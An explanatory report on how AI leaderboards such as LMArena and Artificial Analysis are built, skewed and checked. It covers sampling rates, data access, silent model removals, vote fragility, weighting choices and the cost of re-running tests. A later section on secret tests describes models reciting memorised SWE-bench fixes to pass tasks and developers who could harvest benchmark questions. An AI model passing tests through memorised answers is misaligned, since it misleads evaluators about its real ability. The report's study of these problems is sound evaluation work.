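Both methods compare the service with a reference the auditor already trusts. The older test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does the same, and assumes full access to a faithful copy of the model. For a closed model, the only reference is the developer's own service. An auditor could compare a reseller's service with it to detect a swapped model, but could not use it to detect a swap by the developer.

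Private variants are even harder to check, because Arena removes them from the site after testing and outsiders can no longer query them. In April 2025, however, Arena published battles that included the experimental Maverick's replies, so anyone could run the same prompts on the released weights and compare. If Arena published a sample of replies whenever a privately tested model went on sale, outsiders could do the same with closed models, and developers would have to consider that before signing the confirmation.

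## Do unequal votes, data and removals tilt the ranking?

Unequal votes, data and removals probably tilt the ranking, but nobody has measured by how much. Arena shows some models far more often than others, and its calculation now largely corrects for that. But no calculation can undo what a developer learns from the extra prompts, or replace the votes a retired model never received. Most of the evidence comes from the audit by Singh and colleagues, who combined records of 2 million battles with leaderboard data on 243 public models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025.

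### How often each model appears

Singh and colleagues define a model's sampling rate as the percentage of a day's battles in which it takes part. Using battles they collected on the site in early 2025, they calculated, for each developer, the highest rate that any of its models reached on a single day. This was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta, 3.4% for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and 3.3% for Reka.

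These peaks exaggerate the usual gap. OpenAI's comes from 34 battles out of 100, sampled the day after it released a preview of GPT-4.5, and a sample that small has a margin of about 9 points either way. Google's comes from 52 battles out of 152 and belongs to an unreleased model codenamed "enigma". Google also had 25 models in the sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances at one unusually busy day. (Best-of-N selection inflates scores in the same way.)

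About 38 public models were active that spring and each battle needs two, so with equal odds each model would have appeared in roughly 5% of battles, or fewer once hidden variants took some of the places. Reka's 3.3% is not far below that. Older models from large companies did no better. Claude 3 Opus, for example, never appeared in more than 1.7% of battles. Arena mostly favored a few models rather than penalizing small developers.

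LMArena (2025) confirmed that the boost goes to new models and the best ones, whoever built them. This explains GPT-4.5, which was new and strong, but not all of the differences between models. On 19 March 2025, OLMo 2 32B, a new open-source model from the Allen Institute, appeared in 5 of the 151 battles sampled. An unreleased Meta variant, "gaia", appeared in 27, and together with two other Meta variants it filled 58 of the 302 places in those battles.

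Singh and colleagues would prefer a rule that Chiang and colleagues proposed when they ran the site. It draws a pair of models with odds proportional to how much one more battle would shrink the uncertainty about that pair:

odds ∝ σ/√n − σ/√(n + 1)

Here n is the number of battles the pair has had and σ measures how much their results vary. If two pairs vary equally, a pair with 100 battles is about 32 times as likely to come up as a pair with 1,000. New models would still get extra battles, but models would not get more for being popular. Singh and colleagues found no sign that Arena was using the rule.

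### Does extra exposure raise a rating?

In the Bradley–Terry model, more battles make a rating more precise but not higher. This is only an approximation, though. Some AI models do unusually well against particular opponents, so a rating can depend on which opponents a model faces most often.

Arena responds to the complaint about unequal sampling rates by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pairing occurs. If model X meets Y in 900 battles and Z in 100, an X–Y vote counts one-ninth as much as an X–Z vote, so the two match-ups have equal influence on X's rating. This addresses the complaint fairly well for the scores, but it widens their confidence intervals.

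Arena announced this scheme in July 2025 as "improved" but did not describe the one it replaced, so it is unclear how well the ratings from the audit's period were corrected. Reweighting also changes only the scores, so the developer still keeps the prompts.

### Who receives the prompts

When Arena sends a visitor's prompt to a developer's own servers, the developer can keep it. The request doesn't include the vote, so the developer sees the prompt before it learns which answer the visitor preferred. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers may see neither the prompt nor the vote. Under the policy at the time, it had to ask Arena for a sample of up to 20%.

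Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this traffic from its models' share of battles. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Proprietary models as a whole received 61.4%, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. They class downloadable models as open-weight if the licence is restrictive and as open-source if it is permissive.

Comparing one company with 83 models exaggerates the contrast, because OpenAI and Google each had many models on the site. The audit's totals imply about 119 proprietary models, so the average proprietary model received 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source model. The concentration by company is more worrying, since OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute, Stanford,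 Princeton and UC Berkeley.

Private variants add to the imbalance because each one receives its own prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three for the researchers' experiments, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena objected that the audit's 8.8% share for open-source models left out open-weight models such as Llama, and said its own statistics put open models at 40.9%. The correction is fair for readers who took "open-source" to mean every downloadable model. But the audit's open-source and open-weight groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so little is left to dispute.

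Arena's number may be the less favourable of the two. LMArena described it as the percentage of battles "involving an open model". Each battle has two places, so if 41% of battles include at least one open model and the site pairs models at random, open models fill only about 23% of the places. The complaint is that a few companies receive most of the data, which neither version of the figure measures.

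### Training on Arena to win on Arena

The data matters to the ranking only if it helps a developer win votes. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, evidently thought it might, because it cited the "potential risk of overfitting or benchmark leakage" when asked why it published only 20% of its data. Overfitting here would mean that a model learns the habits of Arena's visitors without getting better in general.

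Singh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. They made three versions, each trained on the same number of examples, about 166,000, and varied only the share that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks.

The researchers then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's team had selected from those its visitors wrote. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

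| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's most quoted number is the 112% increase from the first win rate to the last. Most of the gain came with the first 30% of Arena data. The MMLU score fell slightly and then partly recovered, so the Arena data did not make the model more knowledgeable.

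Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not carry over to the live site. This is a valid objection to the 112% figure. An increase from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 200 points under the rating formula, far more than a leading developer should expect to gain. The starting model was weak at this kind of prompt, and a developer that already trains on many conversations would have less to learn. The AI judge may also have favored a chatty style that the model learned from the Arena examples.

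The objection casts less doubt on the direction of the effect than on its size. Arena's own team built ArenaHard as a cheap substitute for the live site, and its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes. Since training on Arena conversations helps a great deal on ArenaHard, it very probably helps at least somewhat on the live site. Only a test with human voters would show how much, and no one seems to have run one.

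Another weakness, which Arena did not mention, is that the experiment varied the training mix rather than a developer's access to data. The 70% version needed about 116,000 examples, and LMArena had by then released 1.5 million prompts to the public, so a small developer could have trained on much the same mix. Unequal access therefore matters only if the private prompts are better than the public ones, and the most likely reason they would be is that they are newer.

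### Prompts that come back

Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025 to see whether one month's prompts help with the next month's. On average, 20% of a month's prompts were repeats or near-repeats within the same month, with a peak of 26.5% in March. The overlap between months was smaller. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts reappeared word for word, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

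LMArena's claim that nobody can prepare for its prompts is therefore too strong, but repeated prompts alone can't give a developer much advantage. If memorising last month's prompts let a developer's model win 60% of the repeats instead of 50%, its overall win rate would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, or about 5 rating points. Since July 2025, LMArena has discarded most copies of its most common prompts, which should shrink the benefit further.

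Knowing the general mix of prompts probably helps a developer more than knowing individual ones. Arena's visitors favor certain subjects. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A developer with a large recent sample knows which subjects, languages and lengths to expect, and can adjust its training mix without copying any prompts.

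The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, became "a bit suspicious" of the ranking when a Gemini model led it by a wide margin but disappointed him in everyday use, and when small models with little knowledge of the world scored near the top. This is one user's experience, and Arena would answer that its voters simply liked those models.

### The quiet removals

In spring 2025, Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 public models as retired in practice, because these models took part in 10 or fewer battles on average between 3 March and 23 April. They call all 205 "silently deprecated", but that total appears to include models on the official list. Their breakdown by licence implies about 170 unlisted removals, more than three times the number listed.

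The audit found that Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight ones and 89% of open-source ones. With so few models, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of bias against open models. The gap in disclosure was much larger in the same breakdown, with Arena listing more than a third of the proprietary models it retired and almost none of the open ones.

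Arena did not contest the count. It cannot test a model whose developer has switched it off, so some removals are unavoidable, but that excuse is weaker for open models, which anyone can host. Its rule at the time let it retire a model after 3,000 votes if there were two newer models in the same series "and/or" more than three developers offered a better model at the same price or less. Outsiders could not tell whether a model had to meet one condition or both, or which prices counted when Arena got many of its models free.

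### How a removal changes the other ratings

The Bradley–Terry model can use shared opponents to compare two models that never met, so removing a model should be harmless, but only if the contest stays the same. If Tom beats Susan at chess and Susan beats Ronald at tennis, we can't infer how Tom would do against Ronald at either game.

Singh and colleagues simulated what happens when visitors' prompts change. Four models, A to D, are compared in 1,000 battles mostly on task 1 and then 1,000 mostly on task 2. Their strengths differ by task, so B, for example, beats D 90% of the time on task 1 but only 20% of the time on task 2. All four models stay to the end in one run, while the operator removes D halfway through the other.

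The table gives each model's average win rate against the other three, calculated from the paper's probabilities and counting a tie as half a win. The ranks are based on the simplifying assumptions that each half uses only one task and that all available pairs are compared equally often.

| Model | Win rate on task 1 | Win rate on task 2 | Rank if D stays | Rank if D is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
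| A | 48% | 67% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 72% | 40% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 53% | 30% | 4 | 3 |
| D | 27% | 63% | 3 | 4 |

D is poor at task 1 and good at task 2, so removing it leaves its rating stuck at its worst period. The removal also changes the order of the remaining models. B and C no longer face D on task 2, where it would have beaten them 80% and 90% of the time, respectively. A no longer faces an opponent it would usually have beaten. In the researchers' own run, with the tasks slightly mixed, A and D also moved down, while B and C moved up.

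Arena's reweighting does not solve this. If every pairing in the example counts equally, the order with D removed is still B, A, C, D, because reweighting gives D's old battles more weight but adds no new ones. Arena acknowledges in its changelog that once a model is retired "it becomes impossible to collect more votes" for it.

The effect on any one rating in the real table is probably small. The simulation removes a quarter of the models and almost completely reverses B's results against D, whereas Arena has hundreds of models and its prompts change more slowly. The non-English share rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. But neighbours near the top are often a few points apart, so a small effect could still swap two of them.

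A second simulation seems less relevant. It limited which of seven models could face each other, and the ratings put four of them in the wrong order. The Bradley–Terry method does need a chain of battles linking every model, with wins in both directions. But Arena has millions of votes and its old and new models overlap, and Singh and colleagues did not show that it fails to meet this requirement.

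Arena could measure the drift directly by putting a few retired models back online each year, as Chiang and colleagues did with GPT-4 in 2023.

### What has changed since the audit

Arena's clearest response was the public list of retired models, which LMArena promised to maintain from 15 June 2025. The list addresses the complaint about secrecy but not the one about fairness, because there is no quota for each type of model. Arena also doesn't always explain changes. In June 2026 it noted in the changelog that Muse Spark had left the coding leaderboard but gave no reason.

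Arena explained in August 2025 that battles against retired models continue to count towards the ratings of the models that remain. The prompts have since shifted again. The votes that Arena began counting in May 2026, from battles inside ordinary chats, come with longer and harder prompts and more coding. A model retired before March 2026 never faced such prompts, which is the situation in the simulation.

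Arena now says that a public model's odds of appearing in a battle are "typically uniform", with adjustments. Near-equal odds would remove most of the gap that the audit found. The rule that at least 20% of battles must involve only public models would narrow the gap much less, because a handful of developers could still, in principle, see four out of every five prompts before their models were public.

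Nobody outside Arena appears to have measured its sampling rates or data shares since April 2025. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, from November 2026, notes that the platform changes its sampling weights as models come and go, but it uses votes from the period when LMSYS ran the site. Arena's released votes would not be enough to measure these figures if it still removes private battles, as Singh and colleagues found it did. They asked Arena to publish a quarterly record of which models it had tested and removed, and how often each was paired with the others. Arena could compile this from its own logs. Until it does, an outsider would have to sample battles on the site, as in the audit.

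## Can an outsider recompute a ranking, and how firm is it?

Anyone can recompute a ranking from Arena's released votes in a few minutes on a laptop, but it will be a ranking from the summer of 2025. Arena's current table depends on votes and filters that outsiders don't have. The arithmetic behind composite indexes is easy to check, but rerunning the tests is expensive and often impossible. On both kinds of leaderboard, the order near the top can depend on a few votes, a correction or a choice of weights.

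### Recomputing with Arena-Rank

The short example that LMArena supplies with Arena-Rank takes an outsider through four steps:

1. Install the package.
2. Download a file of about 140,000 votes and keep three columns: the two models and the winner.
3. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to those results.
4. Calculate 95% confidence intervals and print the ten highest-rated models.

The file allows further analysis because it also includes the full conversations, the length and formatting of the answers, category labels, and each vote's position in its session (LMArena, 2025). Position matters because one conversation can produce many votes (118 in the longest case). If a visitor continues after voting, the site draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. About 70% of votes came first in their session.

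LMArena compared ratings from these first votes with ratings from all the votes. Counting every vote lowered the ratings of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini models did better in later rounds when the earlier answer they were continuing from came from another Gemini model. LMArena's official table counts every vote. Counting only the first votes is also reasonable, because a model's score then doesn't depend on what another model wrote earlier. An outsider can produce that table by deleting the rows for later votes.

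### What the released votes leave out

The file covers 17 April to 25 July 2025. It holds about 1.5% as many votes as Arena's text leaderboard did in November 2026, and no votes for the models now at the top. Arena has also released the scores from the full history of its published leaderboards, but without the underlying votes. A reader can use that history to see when a rating moved but not why.

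Arena-Rank also covers only the rating calculation, which LMArena separated from the code that prepares the votes. Arena applies its filters for repeated prompts, leaked identities and suspicious voters before that calculation. Arena says the filter for suspicious voters removes people who vote arbitrarily instead of judging the answers. Outsiders can't repeat the voter filter because the main fields LMArena lists identify the session but not the voter, so they don't connect one person's votes across sessions.

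In January 2026 Arena rebuilt the preparation stage to apply its filters more consistently to all votes. It reported minimal changes in rank and warned of larger swings in score for models with few votes. Its report is believable, but nobody outside Arena could check it. Arena also withholds the results of private variants, so outsiders cannot find out how many attempts came before a published score by recomputing the ranking.

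An outsider whose table differs from Arena's can't tell whether the cause is a mistake, a filter or missing votes. Arena could fix most of this without releasing any prompts by publishing the two models, the winner and the date for every vote, and whether a filter removed it.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can be fragile even if an outsider can recompute it perfectly. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they could remove from a leaderboard and still change its leader. Their method fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and estimates how much each vote adds to the gap between two AI models. It then removes the votes that add most to the gap and refits the ratings. Because the refit is exact, every change of leader it finds is real, though the method may miss some.

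Removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model ranked first. GPT-4-0125-preview had led, just ahead of an older version, GPT-4-1106-preview. Both votes were losses by the older version, to models in 43rd and 45th place, and without them it moved into first. (One passage of the paper gives the original order the other way round, but removing a model's losses can only raise it, so the older version must have started second.) Removing three votes changed which models made the top five.

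| Contest | Judges | Removals that change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
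| MT-bench (80 set questions) | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Two votes can have this much effect because surprising results count most in the Bradley–Terry model. A vote's pull on a rating is proportional to the actual result minus the expected one. A model rated 400 points above its opponent should win 91% of the time, so a win pulls its rating up in proportion to 1 − 0.91 = 0.09, and a loss pulls it down in proportion to 0.91. One careless vote for the weaker model therefore cancels about ten expected wins. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, judged both removed votes to be untypical of what users would prefer.

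The result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The top two models were also nearly tied, and close rankings are fragile, as the basketball figure shows. MT-bench's ranking was much firmer, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also covered only six models, so the gaps between them were probably wider.

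The percentages also depend on how many of the leaderboard's votes don't involve the leading models. In mid-November 2026, the first model on Arena's text leaderboard led by 4 points and had 4,273 votes. By the rating formula, removing roughly 50 or 60 of its ordinary wins would erase the lead. Those wins are a little over 1% of the model's own votes, but less than 0.001% of the leaderboard's 9.2 million.

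These near-ties are common. Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models were too small to be significant. Confidence intervals already show most near-ties, but not all of them. In some arenas, Huang and colleagues found that a model ranked as the single clear leader by Arena's interval-based method lost that status after they removed a small fraction of the votes.

Careless voting can also change a ranking. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Researchers have also shown that deliberate vote manipulation can distort the top ranks. Defences include logins, limits on how often people can vote, and filters for suspicious voting like the one Arena uses.

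### Corrections for style and position

Arena's style control works by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(sA − sB + b(xA − xB))/400))

Here x measures a feature of each answer, such as its length, and b is the number of rating points each unit of the feature adds. The software estimates b and the ratings together from the votes.

Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of battles and always writes the longer answer. The plain formula gives A a lead of 35 points. If longer answers win 55% of battles between equally good models across the leaderboard, the corrected formula attributes all 35 points to length and rates the two models equal.

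The style correction treats longer answers the same way whether they are padded or more complete, so it may remove real differences in quality. Arena publishes four of its leaderboards with and without the correction. In August 2025 it stopped applying the correction by default to search results, after noticing that style affected votes differently there. The short Arena-Rank example omits the correction, so anyone checking its output should compare it with the uncorrected table.

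In July 2026 Arena added an adjustment for factual accuracy. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that this adjustment and style control both address the worry that voters choose a wrong answer because it looks good. Style control estimates the effect of presentation, while the factuality adjustment is based on errors found in the answers. Arena found that most OpenAI models rose with the factuality adjustment on, while Anthropic's fell or stayed level. Voters generally preferred Anthropic's models, but OpenAI's newest ones were generally more factual. Which company looks stronger therefore depends partly on whether the adjustment is on.

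In May 2026, Arena introduced two corrections for battles inside ordinary chats, one for answer position and one for models from the same company. Both use the same kind of extra term. LMArena had seen a similar same-company advantage with Gemini a year before. Arena applies both corrections to its text, image, search and document leaderboards.

The changelog doesn't include the size of either bias in points, and outsiders can't estimate it from the July 2025 file, which predates these battles. Arena also planned to add the votes from March to May gradually over the following month, so a rating quoted in May could change in June because of votes from March.

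### How weights choose the winner

The leader of a composite index can change even when the test results stay the same. Suppose model A scores 90, 60 and 50 on three tests, and model B scores 70, 75 and 65.

| Weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 54 + 12 + 10 = 76 | 42 + 15 + 13 = 70 |
| Equal | 66.7 | 70 |

Model A scores 20 points higher than model B on the first test and 15 points lower on each of the others. If the first test has weight w, A's lead is 20w − 15(1 − w) = 35w − 15, which is positive only when w is above 3/7, or about 43%. An operator could reasonably give the first test a weight of 45% and rank A first, or give it 40% and rank B first.

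Weighting the tests in an index differently could change which model ranks first. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, six models each led at least one of its nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led three and came first overall.

The new version also reordered models that had been out for weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the scores from the end of September:

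| Model | 30 September | 27 October (version 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 55 |

Google's model went from one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol to five points behind. Artificial Analysis changed both the tests and the weights, so the totals don't show how much each change contributed to the shift.

Version 5 also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had not yet released the weights. The best model that people could download scored 32, which is 26 points behind the leader.

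Part of the wider gap may come from dropping easy questions. For its physics test, CritPt, the firm removed 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models solved all 30 easy problems, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 69%, a gap of 15 points. The harder set separates the leaders better, but readers may take the wider gap as a sign that open models are falling behind.

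Scores from different versions of an index can't be compared. Artificial Analysis reported 59 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September and 41 by the end of the month, after new versions of the index. A news story that compared the two numbers would wrongly report that the model had become much worse.

### Arena's redefined agent signals

Arena builds its agent leaderboard from signals, which measure how agent sessions go, and it redefined two of them that autumn. One of these, steerability, used to measure how often an agent fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. Under that rule, an agent that needed correcting on 40 of 100 tasks and fixed 32 of them would score 80%, while an agent that needed correcting on 10 of 100 and fixed 7 would score 70%, even though the second agent ended up with 97 tasks right and the first with 92. Since 30 September Arena has judged every turn it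 can, so getting a task right the first time now counts.

The old Bash Recovery signal had a similar flaw. Besides misjudging which commands had failed, it measured how quickly an agent recovered after a failure, so an agent that never failed earned no credit. Its replacement, Bash Reliability, counts failures per command. Arena's changelog entry doesn't list which models changed rank, but Arena promised to put the recalculated scores in its public datasets.

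According to Releasebot, Arena also changed the scale on 18 November, anchoring agent scores to a fixed set of established models so that a model's score no longer drops just because the average model improves. It retired a signal for calls to nonexistent tools as well, since leading models now rarely make them.

These changes all look like improvements, but the documentation has not kept up. An Arena help page uses the November names but still describes Steerability as how often a model produces a satisfactory fix after a correction. Someone who recomputed the signal from that page would get the old score.

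### Running the tests again

Re-running a fixed benchmark avoids the problem of missing votes, but prompts, settings and agent software can all change the result. In a typical case, Epoch AI failed to reproduce Anthropic's score on GPQA Diamond. One response is for a third party to test every model itself under the same conditions and publish everything. Stanford's HELM, started in 2022, did this for language models in general.

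Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, did the same for AI agents. They built one harness that runs tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut the time from weeks to hours and removed common programming errors. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts, and published every log. Comparisons of different models using the same agent software had been rare. Only two of the benchmarks they checked had such results for four or more of the leading models.

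The whole exercise cost about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), a later analysis of the same leaderboard, puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks at about $800, and the total for 242 runs at about $46,000. A university group or a newspaper could afford to check a few models, though not every new release. The leaderboard covers only two agent programs per benchmark, so it provides little evidence of how much the choice of program matters in general.

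Re-running is getting more expensive as tests move from short questions to long jobs. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task on the Artificial Analysis index in September and $6.24 on version 5 a month later. The effort setting has an even larger effect on cost, and it also changes the score. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort for $10.04 per task, and 35 at low effort for $0.98. At low effort it falls just below the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. A re-run that uses the wrong setting could miss the published score by more than 20 points.

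The scoring rule can also magnify small differences. On GDP.pdf, the long-document test, a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every one of the task's roughly 13 criteria. If a model meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes about 25% of the tasks (0.9^13). At 92%, it passes about 34%. An outsider whose grader is slightly more lenient could therefore get a noticeably higher score from the same answers.

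Operators find such effects in their own code. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) stopped a coding test from failing correct programs for running slowly and corrected some answer keys. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had switched to newer grading models, which raised scores slightly but left the rankings mostly unchanged.

Private tests and hidden answers accounted for 20% of the index's weight in version 4.1, 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5, so an outsider can now re-run at most 40% of it, whatever their budget.

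## Do secret tests protect a ranking or hide its faults?

Secret tests both protect a ranking and hide its faults. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models from three companies could recite answers from a popular public coding test. In June, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mostly secret mathematics test that was then 19 months old. Secrecy is also incomplete, because an operator who tests a model through its developer's service has to send the developer the questions.

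Publishing the test questions lets anyone check the answer key, point out unfair tasks and re-run the test, but it increases the risk of contamination, where models are trained on the questions. Secret questions are harder to memorise but also harder to check, so if the answer key is wrong, correct answers will be marked wrong until the operator notices.

### What models remember from public tests

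SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's bug-fixing test, takes its 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The original fixes and the tests that grade a model's work are therefore on the public internet, although the model can't see them during a run.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested how much models had memorised by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach as it went. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced parts of the description and the fix word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment that a programmer had left in the original code.

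A model that can recite a fix when asked may not have used it during the test, but OpenAI also has some evidence that memory raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible because their tests require something the description never mentions. In one, the missing detail was a parameter called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record score rose over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). GPT-5.2 may have passed some of the tasks by guessing well.

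Older tests show the same problem. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on those least similar, with a gap of 32% to 62.5%. Familiar problems may also be easier, so contamination probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Wohnig and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 could fill in hidden answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, 57% of the time, well above chance.

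### What people found when they could look

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and kept 500. It later audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). That is 16% of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

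In about a third of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never gives, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 19%, the tests checked for behaviour the description didn't mention. For example, one task's tests cover three separate bugs, but its description mentions only one.

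Anyone can open those two tasks and check whether OpenAI is right. This is an advantage of public questions, particularly when the auditor's own models are on the leaderboard.

OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and others adopted it too. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its dashboard would track the new test because it gave a clearer signal. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

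OpenAI then audited those 731 tasks and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents re-examined them under a researcher's supervision and counted 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731), while engineers, working five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). The two groups disagreed most about tests lax enough to let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers saw this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

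The leading model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lax tests probably account for some of these passes, and memorization may account for others.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and named no replacement. It now wants experienced developers to write new tests from scratch. It audited only the public tasks, but SWE-Bench Pro also includes tasks made from private code by the same automated method. The private tasks may well have similar faults, which outsiders can't count.

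OpenAI took 18 months to audit its own test, even though the questions were public. However, Ganhotra points out that academic researchers had been reporting contamination and wrong answers in coding benchmarks for years. They could do that only because the questions were public.

### Each run shows the questions to the developer

A closed model's service must read a test question to answer it and may then store it, even if the question was encrypted in transit. The answer key normally stays with the leaderboard operator, but a developer could pay experts or use a stronger model to answer the stored questions, then train its next model on the results.

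The developer would first have to pick out the operator's questions from millions of other requests. This is easy if the questions have an unusual format, such as grids of coloured squares, or if the operator is testing an unreleased model through a special account. One full run would be enough to collect all the questions.

Answer keys can leak the same way when language models do the grading. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to mark its private business projects, so the marking criteria go to three companies it ranks. Web search could also leak questions, because a model may paste part of one into a search box. ARC Prize Foundation switches search off for this reason. Epoch AI has allowed it on FrontierMath, reasoning in its *FrontierMath Tier 4* that the problems are unpublished and that looking up mathematical papers is fair.

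Open weights let operators test a model without sending the questions to its developer, though this can make the results less precise. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on servers run by another company, Fireworks, "for data security". According to the notes in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch used only a random 100 of the 290 problems in the easier tiers. The smaller sample makes the margin of error about 70% wider.

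Otherwise operators rely on the developer's promise to delete the questions, and developers can change their terms. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Claude Fable 5 kept the ARC Prize Foundation from running its verified tests, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes other evaluators holding back private prompts too. Vals AI still published a score on its main index, which consists mostly of private tests, so it must have accepted the 30-day rule or negotiated separate terms.

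No developer is known to have trained on questions it collected this way, but that isn't very reassuring, because outsiders would find such training very hard to detect.

### Who could see FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and the public learned the details in stages. Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. Epoch AI says it asked for permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December. bruce noted on a forum, in *bruce's shortform*, that the 20 December version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Readers still didn't know that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

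Meanwhile OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rivals scored around 2%.

In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch would use them. Epoch conceded that it should have systematically told them an AI company was the sponsor, which its contract did not prevent.

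Epoch also said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. A commenter advised getting this in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. When Epoch later stated the terms, it covered ownership and access but didn't mention the verbal agreement.

Epoch had pointed to a separate holdout set as a safeguard, but the set did not exist yet. Days later it announced that the set would contain 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messaging "muddled" and objected that the real test would use problems nobody at OpenAI had seen.

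Romer has a point. Epoch says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. At a day each, one mathematician could work out all 50 answers for a company in about ten weeks. Withholding the solutions prevents a model from memorising them by accident, but it would not stop a determined developer from working them out.

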